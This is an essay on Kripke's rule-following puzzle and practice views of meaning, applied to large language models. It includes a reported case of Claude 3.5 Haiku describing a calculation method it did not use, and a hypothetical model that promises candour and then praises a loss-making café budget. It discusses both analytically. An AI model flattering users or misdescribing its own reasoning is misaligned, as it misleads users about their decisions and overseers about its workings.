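# Community accounts of rule-following, and whether language models take part in them

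## Following a rule, and why language models raise the question

The central question about rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, is what separates someone who follows a rule from someone, or something, whose behavior merely happens to fit one. The modern discussion goes back to the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, especially his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). It took its present shape with *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Some philosophers in this discussion came to think that following a rule requires a community whose members correct one another and hold one another to what they say. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an awkward new case for that idea. They produce sentences that look like claims and promises, and many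 people and programs judge those sentences, but it is not obvious whether this makes the models members of a community.

In chess, a player castles by moving the king two squares toward a rook and moving the rook over the king to the square beside it. A three-year-old pushing pieces around might make this move when the rules allow it. Her move accords with the rule because it fits what the rule lays down, whether or not the rule guided her. But she isn't playing chess, so she can't castle by mistake when the rules forbid it. Her grandmother, castling at the same point in a real game, follows the rule, because she acts under a standard by which her move can be correct or mistaken. If she castles after her king has already moved, she has made a mistake, and she will take the move back when her opponent points it out.

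*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) describes the ordinary notion of following a rule in terms of intention. A person who follows a rule is trying to bring her behavior in line with a rule she has grasped. Boghossian borrows an example from Crispin Wright, in which a chess player who castles correctly must both see how the pieces stand and know whether that position permits the move. But he points out that trying to do something is already a state of mind with a content, something the person can get right or wrong. The ordinary notion therefore cannot explain how anything comes to be correct or incorrect in the first place.

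When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from the company Anthropic, for 36 + 59, it outputs 95, which accords with the rule of addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they examined the model's internal computation. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

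The model may still have been following the rule of addition, because the rule determines which answer is right but not how to reach it. Plenty of people get to 95 by adding 36 and 60 and then subtracting 1. The mismatch does show that the model's description of its own steps is poor evidence of what those steps were.

A stricter test also specifies the method. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a procedure that adds the last digits, carries, and repeats on the remaining digits, and asked them to write out every intermediate state and then the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, got 90 sums right but executed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of Qwen3-32B and would presumably do better.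 But even a model that got every sum and every intermediate state right would only show more accord with the rule, and the question would still be whether it was following the rule. Kripke's puzzle explains why more correct answers would not settle that question.

### Plus and quus

Jones has done plenty of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has a limit like this, because there are infinitely many numbers and a person can only do finitely many sums. Kripke picks a low one for convenience. Someone asks Jones to add 68 and 57, and she works it out and says 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5.

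The skeptic does not dispute that 68 and 57 sum to 125. His claim is about what Jones has meant by "+" all these years. Perhaps, he suggests, she meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 38 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
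| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Jones has only ever added numbers below 57, and for such numbers the first line of the definition makes quus the same as plus. Even if she had correctly added all 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, her record would still fit both functions equally well.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy, but he argues that if it is false, something must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two requirements for this. It has to be a fact that amounts to Jones's meaning plus and not quus, and it has to show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, considering what she meant. As Boghossian stresses, the skeptic lets Jones consult every fact about her past behavior and thoughts, so the puzzle is not about bad memory. If she still cannot find the fact that picks out plus, the natural conclusion is that there was no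 such fact.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen retells Kripke's example of the word "table", which might have meant "tabair", where a tabair is a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair if it is there. If someone has never used the word at the Eiffel Tower, their past uses fit both meanings. Jones cannot answer the skeptic by saying that she learned a general instruction for adding, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the lot. The skeptic will ask what she meant by "count", and then what she meant by the words that explain "count". The practice views that descend from Wittgenstein try to stop this regress.

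Kripke presented the skeptic's reasoning as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and never endorsed it. He went through about ten candidate facts on Jones's behalf, one of which has attracted far more discussion than the rest.

### The dispositional answer

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, Jones had never seen 68 + 57 before today, but if someone had asked her last week, she would have said 125. Dispositionalists hold that her meaning plus consists in her being disposed to give sums. A person who meant quus would be disposed to say 5. This is a rather good reply to the puzzle as first stated, because dispositions extend beyond what someone has actually done.

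The first standard objection is that dispositions do not extend far enough. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The skeptic therefore introduces "skaddition", a function that gives the same answers as addition for all numbers small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Every answer Jones would ever give is consistent with both addition and skaddition.

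The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in this way too. The glass on the table would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone got it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives a rejoinder from Boghossian's later work. A glass on Alpha Centauri is still the same sort of glass, but to add those numbers Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe, and what a creature with such a brain would answer reveals little about Jones. The creature would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give Jones the makings of a world champion. The rejoinder seems right. Adding the proviso "if she managed to carry out her intentions" would not rescue Blackburn's reply, because what she intends by "+" is what is in dispute.

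The other standard objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Most people would say that he means plus and has made a mistake. But if Smith means whatever function his answers fit, then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren responds by counting only the answers a speaker would stably give when sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who gives sums might still mean some quus-like function and be getting it wrong every time, unless "normal conditions" are implicitly defined to include meaning plus. The force of this objection depends on how far one accepts the skeptic's terms. A dispositionalist can answer that giving sums, stably and soberly, simply is meaning plus.

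Dispositions determine what Jones *will* say, but meaning is supposed to settle what she *should* say. Kripke thought that nearly all the trouble came from this difference. Philosophers use the term "normativity" for the difference between what someone does and what it would be correct to do.

Dispositionalism still has defenders. In Verheggen's volume, Henry Jackman argues that Kripke attacked a version that ties each word to its own set of dispositions, and that one that considers a speaker's use of language as a whole can answer the objections. David Lewis replied differently. He argued that adding is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction", so adding is the better candidate for what Jones meant. Anyone who accepts one of these replies has less reason to appeal to a community.

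### Looking beyond the individual

Language models illustrate the objection from error. When Barman and colleagues lengthened the numbers from five digits to 35, Qwen3-32B fell from 90 percent of sums right to 39 percent. The other 61 percent look like plain mistakes, but if the model's dispositions fix the function, then it is computing some very odd function flawlessly. It might revise some answers on a second look, but then the skeptic will ask why the second answer counts and the first does not. The standard that makes the wrong sums mistakes came from the people who wrote the prompt and checked the answers.

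Kripke brings in the community by much the same argument. In Boghossian's reconstruction, if we consider a person in isolation, we find only what she is inclined to say, so nobody could ever be in a position to say that she should have answered differently. But meaning requires the possibility of error. Other people make error possible because her answers can disagree with theirs. Kripke builds this into his account of assertibility conditions, the circumstances in which a community counts a statement as properly made. Boghossian is not persuaded that other people are needed, since one could say that Jones means addition on the ground that she has mostly given the sum so far, without mentioning anyone else.

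*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the communal view to machines. It argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Any flaw in Kripke's step is also a flaw in this argument. A further difficulty is that language models receive plenty of evaluation and correction. Barman and colleagues respond that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. This is a fair description of benchmarks, but a much less fair one of how people make and use these models.

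### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes the rules of English or addition into it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide its training into two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network processes text, often trillions of words of it, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "To be or not to", for example, it should come to give "be" the highest probability. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, over a vast number of examples, to improve these predictions. The resulting model continues text well but is still bad at holding a conversation.

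Developers then train the model further, first on sample exchanges that show the form a conversation should take, and then using responses that people have ranked. This later step, preference training, adjusts the model to produce outputs that assessors rank higher. An assessor is anyone or anything that judges a performance, such as a paid rater, a user or another model. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from a model's initial training to predict tokens that it does nothing else, since a training objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does. Similarly, a model trained to produce outputs that assessors call honest is not necessarily honest.

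### Bound, or graded

Suppose a user tells a language model that she plans to put her savings into a café, and asks it to be candid. The model replies, "I will tell you if your plan is bad." Ten minutes later she pastes in a budget in which the rent is higher than the expected revenue, and the model calls it a promising start. Has the model broken its word, or has it just produced two sentences of the kind raters tend to like, the second of which a careful rater would mark down?

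A friend who said this would undoubtedly undertake a commitment. A commitment is the status of being answerable for a claim or a course of action, and for what follows from it. People undertake a commitment by doing something that makes it proper for others to attribute it to them, which means treating them as bound by it. They need not privately intend to keep it, so a friend who never meant to be candid is still bound, and the café owner can still say "you told me you would."

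A wine at a competition is at the other extreme. The judges mark it down for a thin finish, by a standard they share, and they may well be right. But the wine is only scored, meaning that others judge it by their standards and it has no commitments of its own. Many speakers who undertake commitments are scored too. A student in an oral exam receives a grade, but she also has to stand by what she said.

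The café case raises the same problem as 68 + 57, because nobody had shown the model this budget before. If what the model said committed it to anything, "bad" had to cover plans that nobody had yet described, and something had to make praising this one a failure to do what it had said. Otherwise the praise is consistent with some quus-like sense of "bad". On the community accounts, the standard depends on people who hold speakers to their words. People do complain when a model's outputs don't match its earlier ones, but they also shout at vending machines, so complaints alone don't show that the model is answerable. Telling the two cases apart requires an account of what a community has to do to make a speaker answerable, and of what the speaker has to do in return.

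## Kripke's skeptical solution: agreement as the license to say that someone follows a rule

Kripke begins his reply to the skeptic by conceding that Jones will never find a fact that makes it true that she means plus and not quus. A "straight" solution would produce the missing fact, so he calls his own reply a "skeptical" solution. He took the strategy from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who conceded that nobody observes one event forcing another to happen, and then explained why people still talk about causes.

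Kripke concedes that no fact settles what anyone means by any word, but he does not accept what seems to follow, that nobody means anything and the skeptic's own sentences are meaningless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his position using a distinction drawn by George Wilson. The "basic" skeptical conclusion is that no fact about Jones constitutes her meaning plus, and the "radical" one is that there is no such thing as meaning anything. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only with an extra premise, that people can properly say "Jones means plus" only if some fact about Jones corresponds to the sentence. Kripke accepts the basic conclusion but rejects this premise.

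Kripke drops the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its truth conditions, the state of affairs that would make it true. On that view, "The cat is on the mat" is true if a certain cat is on a certain mat, and "Jones means plus" should work the same way. Kripke instead asks when it is appropriate to assert a sentence, and what good it does people to assert it then. The answer to the first question gives the sentence's assertibility conditions.

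Kripke's example for the second question is a grocer who reads a slip with "five red apples" on it and hands over an apple for each numeral up to five. Customers get the number they asked for because the grocer counts as they do. It is useful to be able to say which grocers mean five by "five", because customers could not rely on one who counted normally up to four and then handed over the whole crate.

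### Who may say it, and when

Jones herself may say that she means plus, and that she ought to answer 125, when she is confidently inclined to give that answer. She has nothing deeper to appeal to, but nobody faults her for answering an addition problem without first refuting a skeptic. Kloeg (2013) points out in *Community Rules* that Kripke relies here on Wittgenstein's distinction between speaking without justification and speaking wrongfully.

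Other people are entitled to say that Jones means plus when her answers agree with the ones they are inclined to give. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke requires agreement "in enough cases, especially the simple ones", and adds that her wrong answers should not often be bizarre, but should look like slips in a procedure that everyone shares. This second condition allows for error, since her neighbors can disagree with her however sure she feels.

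People say that if Jones means plus, she will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and they take this to describe how her meaning produces her answer. Kripke inverts the conditional: if she does not answer 125, and keeps failing in similar ways, others will stop saying that she means plus. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, describes the conditional, read this way, as a test for membership in the community of "+" users. To say that Jones means plus is to admit her to that community, and people withdraw the admission if her answers turn strange and stay strange. They can do this informally, for example by no longer letting her work the till in a shop.

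Kripke warns his readers not to take him to mean that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever most people would say. Such a definition would be a truth condition, and it would amount to the dispositional answer from his puzzle with the whole community in place of Jones. Kripke instead describes when people call an answer right or wrong. An accountant who wants to know whether a column of figures is correct adds it up again rather than asking what most people would say. The distinction is easy to blur, however. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the communal condition, "green" applies to an object if and only if others are inclined to apply it. Taken at face value, this is the kind of definition Kripke rejects.

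### A teacher, a child and a language model

Kripke illustrates the conditions with a teacher and a small child learning to add. On small sums, the child has to be right nearly all the time. If she insists that 2 + 3 is 7 and 2 + 2 is 3, the teacher will say that she is not adding yet, and probably not following any rule. Once she can do small sums reliably, he allows more mistakes on larger ones, provided that she gets a fair number right and her mistakes look like failed attempts at the proper procedure. For example, a child who writes 115 for 68 + 57 has forgotten to carry, but one who firmly gives 5 for every sum containing a number above 56 is doing something other than adding.

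The teacher's only basis for calling an answer "right" is that he would give the same one. He never observes addition in the child's mind. At some point in the school year he just begins to say that she can add, and this changes how he treats her later answers. In September he took 115 as a sign that she couldn't add yet, but in June he treats the same answer as a slip and expects her to fix it.

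A language model does well by these standards. Current models almost always get small sums right. The first-person condition is harder to apply, but after "68 + 57 =" a model assigns nearly all of its probability to the tokens for 125, which is an inclination in a fairly plain sense. Perhaps nothing in the model feels confident, but it is not clear that Kripke's account requires the feeling, since he describes Jones as applying her rule "blindly".

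Results are more mixed on the teacher's remaining requirement, that the work should show the procedure. Barman and colleagues required models to write out every step of their additions, and found that most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit sums came with faulty working. A teacher who saw this in a pupil's work would suspect that the answers had come from somewhere else. She might still say that the pupil can add, but deny that he was following the procedure she had set. Saying that someone can add and saying that he is following a particular procedure have different assertibility conditions, and a model can meet those for the first without meeting those for the second.

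### How much agreement is enough?

Kripke doesn't say how much agreement is required, and a recent exam shows how awkward it would be to set a number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants built from a seed question. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to about 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants.

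Chance alone would produce some of this fall. Someone who is right 97 percent of the time, with errors occurring at random, gets four questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. And if a friend sometimes miscounted mugs in a photograph, people would still say that he can count. They would wonder about his eyesight, and visual perception did account for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers.

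But by Kripke's standard, these failures should carry more weight than their number alone would give them. He gives special weight to simple cases and excuses errors only when they are not bizarre. Kelly and colleagues picked their seed questions for simplicity and for what they call "shock value", meaning that it is surprising when a leading model fails them. The questions are therefore close to the cases that are decisive under Kripke's conditions.

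A teacher can rely on small sums because children's success on easy problems is linked to their success on hard ones, and the easy ones come first. Leading language models can prove difficult theorems and still miscount a few mugs, so their performance on a few simple cases is a much poorer guide to what they will do elsewhere. The criteria developed around human learners, and people who apply them to models have to work out afresh which cases to check.

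How much agreement is enough to say that Jones means plus also depends on what people will use the judgment for. Agreement in 97 cases out of 100 is enough if he is setting the table, but not if he is a nurse working out doses. This fits Kripke's second question, about the use of such talk, but it oddly implies that the same answers can justify saying that Jones means plus in one setting and not in another. Most people think that he either means plus or doesn't, whereas on Kripke's account there is only the practice of saying so.

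### A test drawn from the puzzle

Barman and colleagues have tried to turn the puzzle into a better test. They infer from it that a model that does well on familiar or slightly unfamiliar problems may still depart from the expected answers on less familiar ones. In October 2026 they proposed testing two abilities that they think let a speaker go beyond the examples. Abstraction is turning a particular case into a general formula. Recursion is applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output, as in their addition test. They tested ten freely available models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026.

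To test abstraction, they used 214 school word problems, each paired with a problem that has the same structure but a different story. In their example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the general formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each, earning $3,485. The researchers also recorded how often the models solved the second problem directly.

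| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the second problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Solves it using its own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Solves it using its own formula, with a wider range of numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models do about equally well on direct answers, but the smaller one is much worse at using a formula it has just written. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems, then got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the wider range.

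A separate set of 500 geometry questions stated the rule, for instance the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked the models for a yes or no answer with working. Because guessing would get about half of these right, the researchers also checked the working. Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave sound derivations for nearly all of their correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, got the answer right with sound working 69 percent of the time.

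These results are good evidence that the models apply a rule less reliably than their right answers suggest, but they do less to answer Kripke's skeptic. Barman and colleagues complain that earlier tests, which fixed a rule in advance and tried it on new data, showed only mastery of "another finite extension of uses". The same is true of their own tests, because a model that wrote (a − b − c) × d and applied it correctly a million times could still mean something quus-like by the minus sign.

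The skeptical solution makes better sense of the experiment than the skeptical argument does. A careful teacher would work through formulas and intermediate steps before saying that a pupil had got the idea. The solution also helps decide which failures matter. Most adults adding two 35-digit numbers by hand and recording every state would slip somewhere, and nobody would conclude that they didn't mean plus. So a model's collapse at 35 digits counts less against saying that it means plus than faulty working at five digits does.

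### Crusoe

If agreement with others is what permits people to say that someone follows a rule, then a person who has never met anyone poses a problem. Kripke considers a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth. Suppose this Crusoe uses the word "green" and one day confidently applies it to something blue. Because no one is there to disagree, whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein remarked of such a case that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

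Kripke allows that a physically isolated person can follow rules, but he argues that nobody can make sense of rule-following while considering a person in isolation. When we say that Crusoe follows rules, Kripke writes, "we are taking him into our community" and judging him by our own criteria.

Simon Blackburn, who also defended the dispositional answer, objected that this proves nothing about Crusoe. As Kloeg reports the argument, people also use their own criteria to judge whether there is a tree on the island, yet the tree would be there whatever anybody thought. Likewise, Crusoe may have had a technique on his own. In an example from Michael Dummett, a Rubik's Cube washes up on the beach and Crusoe learns to solve it. It would be ridiculous to say that whatever seems right to him is right, since he will often see from the cube that he has failed.

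This is a strong objection, though the cube doesn't fully replace a neighbor. Crusoe can see that the colors don't match, but the cube doesn't show him whether he departed from his method or followed a bad one faithfully, and the skeptic asked which method he was following. Boghossian makes a simpler point, which Kloeg endorses. Kripke describes the conditions under which people actually say that someone means something. Even if those conditions always involve a community, it follows only that our language isn't solitary, not that a solitary language is impossible.

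Kloeg accepts the communal account and counts Crusoe as a member of the human community. A language model can't qualify that way. Kripke's own condition is weaker, since taking someone into the community requires only that people apply their criteria to him. Crusoe can therefore be a member without meeting any others or knowing that they exist. A model could qualify on the same terms, but so far this is a very thin sort of membership.

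### Can everyone be wrong?

Blackburn also applied the puzzle to the community. All the people who will ever live will add only finitely many numbers, so their combined dispositions fit addition no better than a version of skaddition that gives 5 only for sums too long for any of them to do. So if Jones's dispositions are too few to settle what she means, the community's are too.

This objection is decisive against the view that communal dispositions *constitute* meaning, but Kripke's warning about majority definitions shows that he does not hold that view. He treats people's agreement as a brute fact and never claims that it singles out addition. This defense, however, is open to a complaint from the philosopher Warren Goldfarb, mentioned in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that assertibility conditions only describe what people do. They let us say that Jones's neighbors will say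 she should have answered 125, whereas the original demand was to explain how it could be that she *should* have. A defender can reply that "Jones should have answered 125" is one more sentence with assertibility conditions, and that there is no further "should" to explain. Anyone who found the dispositional answer inadequate because it lacked normativity will probably find this reply inadequate too.

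Communities sometimes make mistakes together, and a related worry is that Kripke's account rules this out. In 1873 the English mathematician William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places, but he had gone wrong at the 528th, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. Kripke can accommodate this case, because people who later recalculated pi by a method Shanks also accepted could say that he had been wrong all along. An error that everyone would make, and would repeat on every check, is harder for him, because nobody could ever properly call it an error. Kripke says only that no one would feel justified in calling the answer wrong, not that it would therefore be correct. This is consistent, but it leaves him unable to say what would make the answer wrong.

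### Wright's tiger and Kusch's reply

Wright has a deeper objection. He thinks the skeptical solution undermines itself. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there are no facts about what statements mean, it is hard to see how there could be facts about whether they are true. Wright compares this to deciding whether an exhibition is worth a visit. If that depends partly on how well the curators have presented the exhibits, and good presentation is not an entirely factual matter, then whether the exhibition is worth a visit is not entirely factual either. By this reasoning no statement states a fact, including the statement that there are no facts about meaning, which the skeptic had presented as a discovery.

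Wright adds a second argument. Kripke says that people associate certain assertibility conditions with "Jones means addition", but the skeptic can ask whether anyone associated those conditions with it yesterday. A teacher's past use of "she can add" also fits deviant conditions, under which the teacher should, until the end of term, say it of pupils who agree with her, and afterwards say it of pupils who disagree with her. If the skeptic was right about Jones, nothing in the teacher's behavior or thoughts rules these conditions out. Wright concludes that anyone who accepts the skeptical argument has no hope of containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar verdict on the proposal that talk of meaning has some function other than stating facts, because a sentence with any function has correct and incorrect uses, and something has to settle which are which.

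Martin Kusch defended Kripke against his critics in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). On his reading, the skeptic defeats a picture Kusch calls meaning determinism, in which a state of Jones's mind fixes in advance how she ought to use "+" in every future case, and so explains and justifies what she says. Someone who rejects this picture can still speak of facts and truth in the everyday sense. When Jones's neighbors may properly say that she means plus, they may also say that it is true, or a fact, that she means plus. Adding "it is true" or "it is a fact" doesn't change the claim, and in particular doesn't bring back a hidden state that makes it true.

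This seems a good answer to Wright's first argument, which works only if Kripke has banned talk of facts about meaning altogether. The second argument is harder to answer. A follower of Kusch can say that the teacher associates the ordinary conditions with "she can add", and that other people may properly say this of the teacher on the usual grounds. That reply is circular if the aim was to explain meaning without presupposing it, but not a problem if the aim was only to describe how people talk about meaning once they have stopped looking for something more basic that explains it.

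### A participant or a reliable instrument

Hardly anyone would say that a pocket calculator means plus, even though it agrees with the community about sums more often than any member does and has never given a bizarre answer to a simple sum. It also fits Wright's gloss of the community of "+" users as those whose uses of the sign can "generally be depended upon". If the calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57, people say that it is broken. Kripke noticed, when he considered machines as an answer to the skeptic, that what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, so the standard for the calculator's answers comes from the people who made it.

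In *Kripke's Wittgenstein: The Meaning Sceptic*, Ali Hossein Khani uses the example of a parrot to argue that agreement, training and correction are not enough to make something a speaker. People can train a parrot to make the right noise at the right object, and correct it when it errs, but the parrot is still not a speaker. He doubts that more complex dispositions would make the difference, since a human infant starts out much like a baby parrot and has the same trainers. He thinks the difference is the ability to judge that something is so, which involves grasping concepts, and the skeptical solution does not allow for grasped concepts.

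The argument about infants is weak, because an infant's dispositions grow more complex, and that complexity might be what makes her a speaker. This matters for language models, which can explain why the answer is "four" and not "five" and can use "four" in a recipe, while a parrot that says "four" can do neither. But Hossein Khani is right that agreement alone doesn't distinguish a speaker from a parrot or a calculator.

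One possible difference is that Jones judges other people, while the calculator does not. Her neighbors decide whether she means plus, but she also decides whether they do, and her verdict is part of what the community thinks. A language model can mark a child's worksheet and point out where she forgot to carry, but whether its marks count as the community's own depends on whether it is a member. On Kripke's conditions, that depends on how well its answers agree with those of existing members. If agreement is the only requirement, an accurate model is already a member, and so is the calculator. Excluding the calculator would require a condition about something other than its answers.

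## Practice views: training, custom and agreement in judgment

Philosophers who hold practice views distinguish a speaker from a pocket calculator by looking beyond the answers to the practice they belong to: how people learn to give such answers, what they use them for, and how they correct one another. A practice, in this sense, is a shared, learned way of acting in which people treat performances as right or wrong, though some of these philosophers doubt that a practice must be shared. All of these philosophers start from a regress that Wittgenstein described.

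### The regress of interpretations

Fultner (1989), in *Rules in Context*, uses an example to show that no order is so precise that nobody could misunderstand it. Claire tells Roger to do the dishes, and he goes down to his pottery studio and starts making plates. If Claire explains that she wants him to wash the dishes, Roger might brush a thin wash of glaze over them. Each explanation adds more words that he can misunderstand.

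In §198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, someone asks how a rule can show him what to do, since anything he does will fit the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". An interpretation is just another way of stating the rule, and a person still has to apply it. If applying a rule always required an interpretation, applying that interpretation would require another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever apply a rule.

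In §201 Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox. No rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to accord with it. But then any action can also be made to conflict with it, so there is no difference between accord and conflict. Kripke built his skeptic's argument on this passage. In the next paragraph, however, Wittgenstein traces the paradox to a misunderstanding. He says there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", which we see in what people call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. If Roger followed the order in the ordinary way, for example, he would turn on the tap without interpreting the order at all. Wittgenstein suggests keeping the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another, as Claire does when she says "wash" instead of "do".

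According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that an act of interpreting must always come between an expression and its use. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, disagrees with the many readers who think §201 attacks a definite theory, because he thinks the section undermines itself. But the regress of interpretations is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with interpreting, whatever Wittgenstein intended. Practice views need to explain how people can understand a rule without interpreting it.

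### Training, custom and agreement

Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with where a walker goes. His first answer is that the walker has been trained to react to the sign in a particular way. He objects that this explains only what causes the reaction, and adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. A farmer could train his dog to turn left reliably at a painted post, but the dog would not be going by a signpost.

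Because of the custom, a walker's turn can be right or wrong. In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two people whose yells and foot-stamping could be translated, by suitable rules, into a game of chess. He asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing. He says that the list of rules, the teaching and the daily playing of the game connect a person with the rules of chess, and these two people have none of that.

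Training explains how the regress stops. In §208 a teacher continues a pattern, the pupil copies him, and the teacher holds him back or urges him on with signs of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The teacher isn't hiding a deeper understanding that the pupil has to guess. If someone asked the teacher why he continues the pattern as he does, he too would soon run out of reasons and simply go on. Wittgenstein calls this training *Abrichtung*, the usual German word for training animals. Fultner admits that the word encourages people to read Wittgenstein as reducing rule-following to conditioned responses, a reading she thinks is uncharitable.

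Sections 240 to 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations* add agreement to training and custom. Mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein counts this lack of dispute as part of the framework on which language works. People must agree in judgments as well as in definitions. If ten people measured the same table and got ten different lengths between 40 centimeters and three meters, then ten others the next day, they might all define "centimeter" in the same way, but there would be no such thing as measuring. People need this agreement to have a technique of measuring, but the technique, not a vote, settles how long the table is, just as adding settles an accountant's total.

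### Can one person have a practice?

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, thought that following a rule requires a community. A person alone, like Kripke's Crusoe, would have only what seems right to her, and in §202 Wittgenstein says that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. Checking one memory against another would not help her, and Wittgenstein compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

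The sociologist David Bloor reached the same conclusion by comparing rules to money. A banknote is worth twenty pounds because people generally treat it as such, and no one can give it that value alone. Past uses of a word don't determine its next use, so on Bloor's view the group settles what counts as going on correctly. The American philosopher Meredith Williams argued from how people learn. A beginner's first efforts are not yet judgments, and they pass for judgments only because competent speakers treat them that way and supply the background the beginner lacks. Hers seems the best of the three arguments, because it gives other people a role beyond outvoting the individual.

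The Oxford philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that a practice has to be regular but need not be social. Wittgenstein's text gives them a good deal of support. In §199 he asks whether only one person could follow a rule, only once in his life, and answers that there cannot have been only one *occasion*. In §243 he imagines people who speak only in monologue, whose language an explorer might translate. Malcolm's defenders can point out that there are several of these people, and that Wittgenstein never says how they learned to talk.

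Baker and Hacker's main argument is that nothing needs to connect a rule with its applications. Someone who writes 1004 after 1000 when told to keep adding 2 has misunderstood the rule, rather than formed an unusual opinion about what it requires. A community cannot supply the connection because none is missing. A solitary person does need a technique complex enough to include checking and correcting. Crusoe's Rubik's Cube gave him one such check, and a color chart on the wall of his hut would let him check his use of "green", although he could misread the chart, as a whole village could.

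The technique must also be one that somebody else *could* learn. Wittgenstein describes a man who runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line and draws a second line with the other point, opening and closing the compasses as he goes. He watches the first line intently, as if it determined his movements. But nobody can learn his way of following the line, so he is not following a rule. This condition excludes many cases, but a person living alone can satisfy it.

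Interpersonalism lies between these two positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Verheggen distinguishes communitarians, who think that a speaker must mean what some community means by its words, from interpersonalists, who think only that she must have used words to communicate with others. Verheggen, following the American philosopher Donald Davidson, is an interpersonalist. To have standards, a speaker must be aware that she could be mistaken, and Verheggen thinks she gets this awareness from talking with another person about a world they share, though the two need not use their words in the same way.

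A language model is not isolated like Crusoe, since it gets its words from the writing of millions of people. The dispute bears on models mainly because the two sides give different weight to a speaker's past. Suppose a woman woke up speaking fluent Hungarian, and could also explain and correct other people's Hungarian. Baker and Hacker's account implies that she follows the rules of Hungarian, however she acquired the ability. Williams makes learning part of what gives a speaker's words their standing, so Williams has more reason to ask where the woman's ability came from.

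### McDowell's refusal

John McDowell thinks it is a mistake to try to explain correctness in terms of something simpler. If we describe people only as making noises and nodding at one another's noises, nothing in the description makes any noise correct, however large the community is. On his view, people who share a language hear what others mean in their words, without first hearing sounds and then interpreting them. Training and custom matter because they are how people learn to hear this way, so an account of training that leaves out meaning also leaves out what the pupil has learned.

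Fultner objects to Kripke on similar grounds. On Kripke's account, the community answers to no standard beyond itself, so she does not see how its corrections could make one member's performance right or wrong. She appeals instead to a background understanding that the community shares and nobody could put fully into words.

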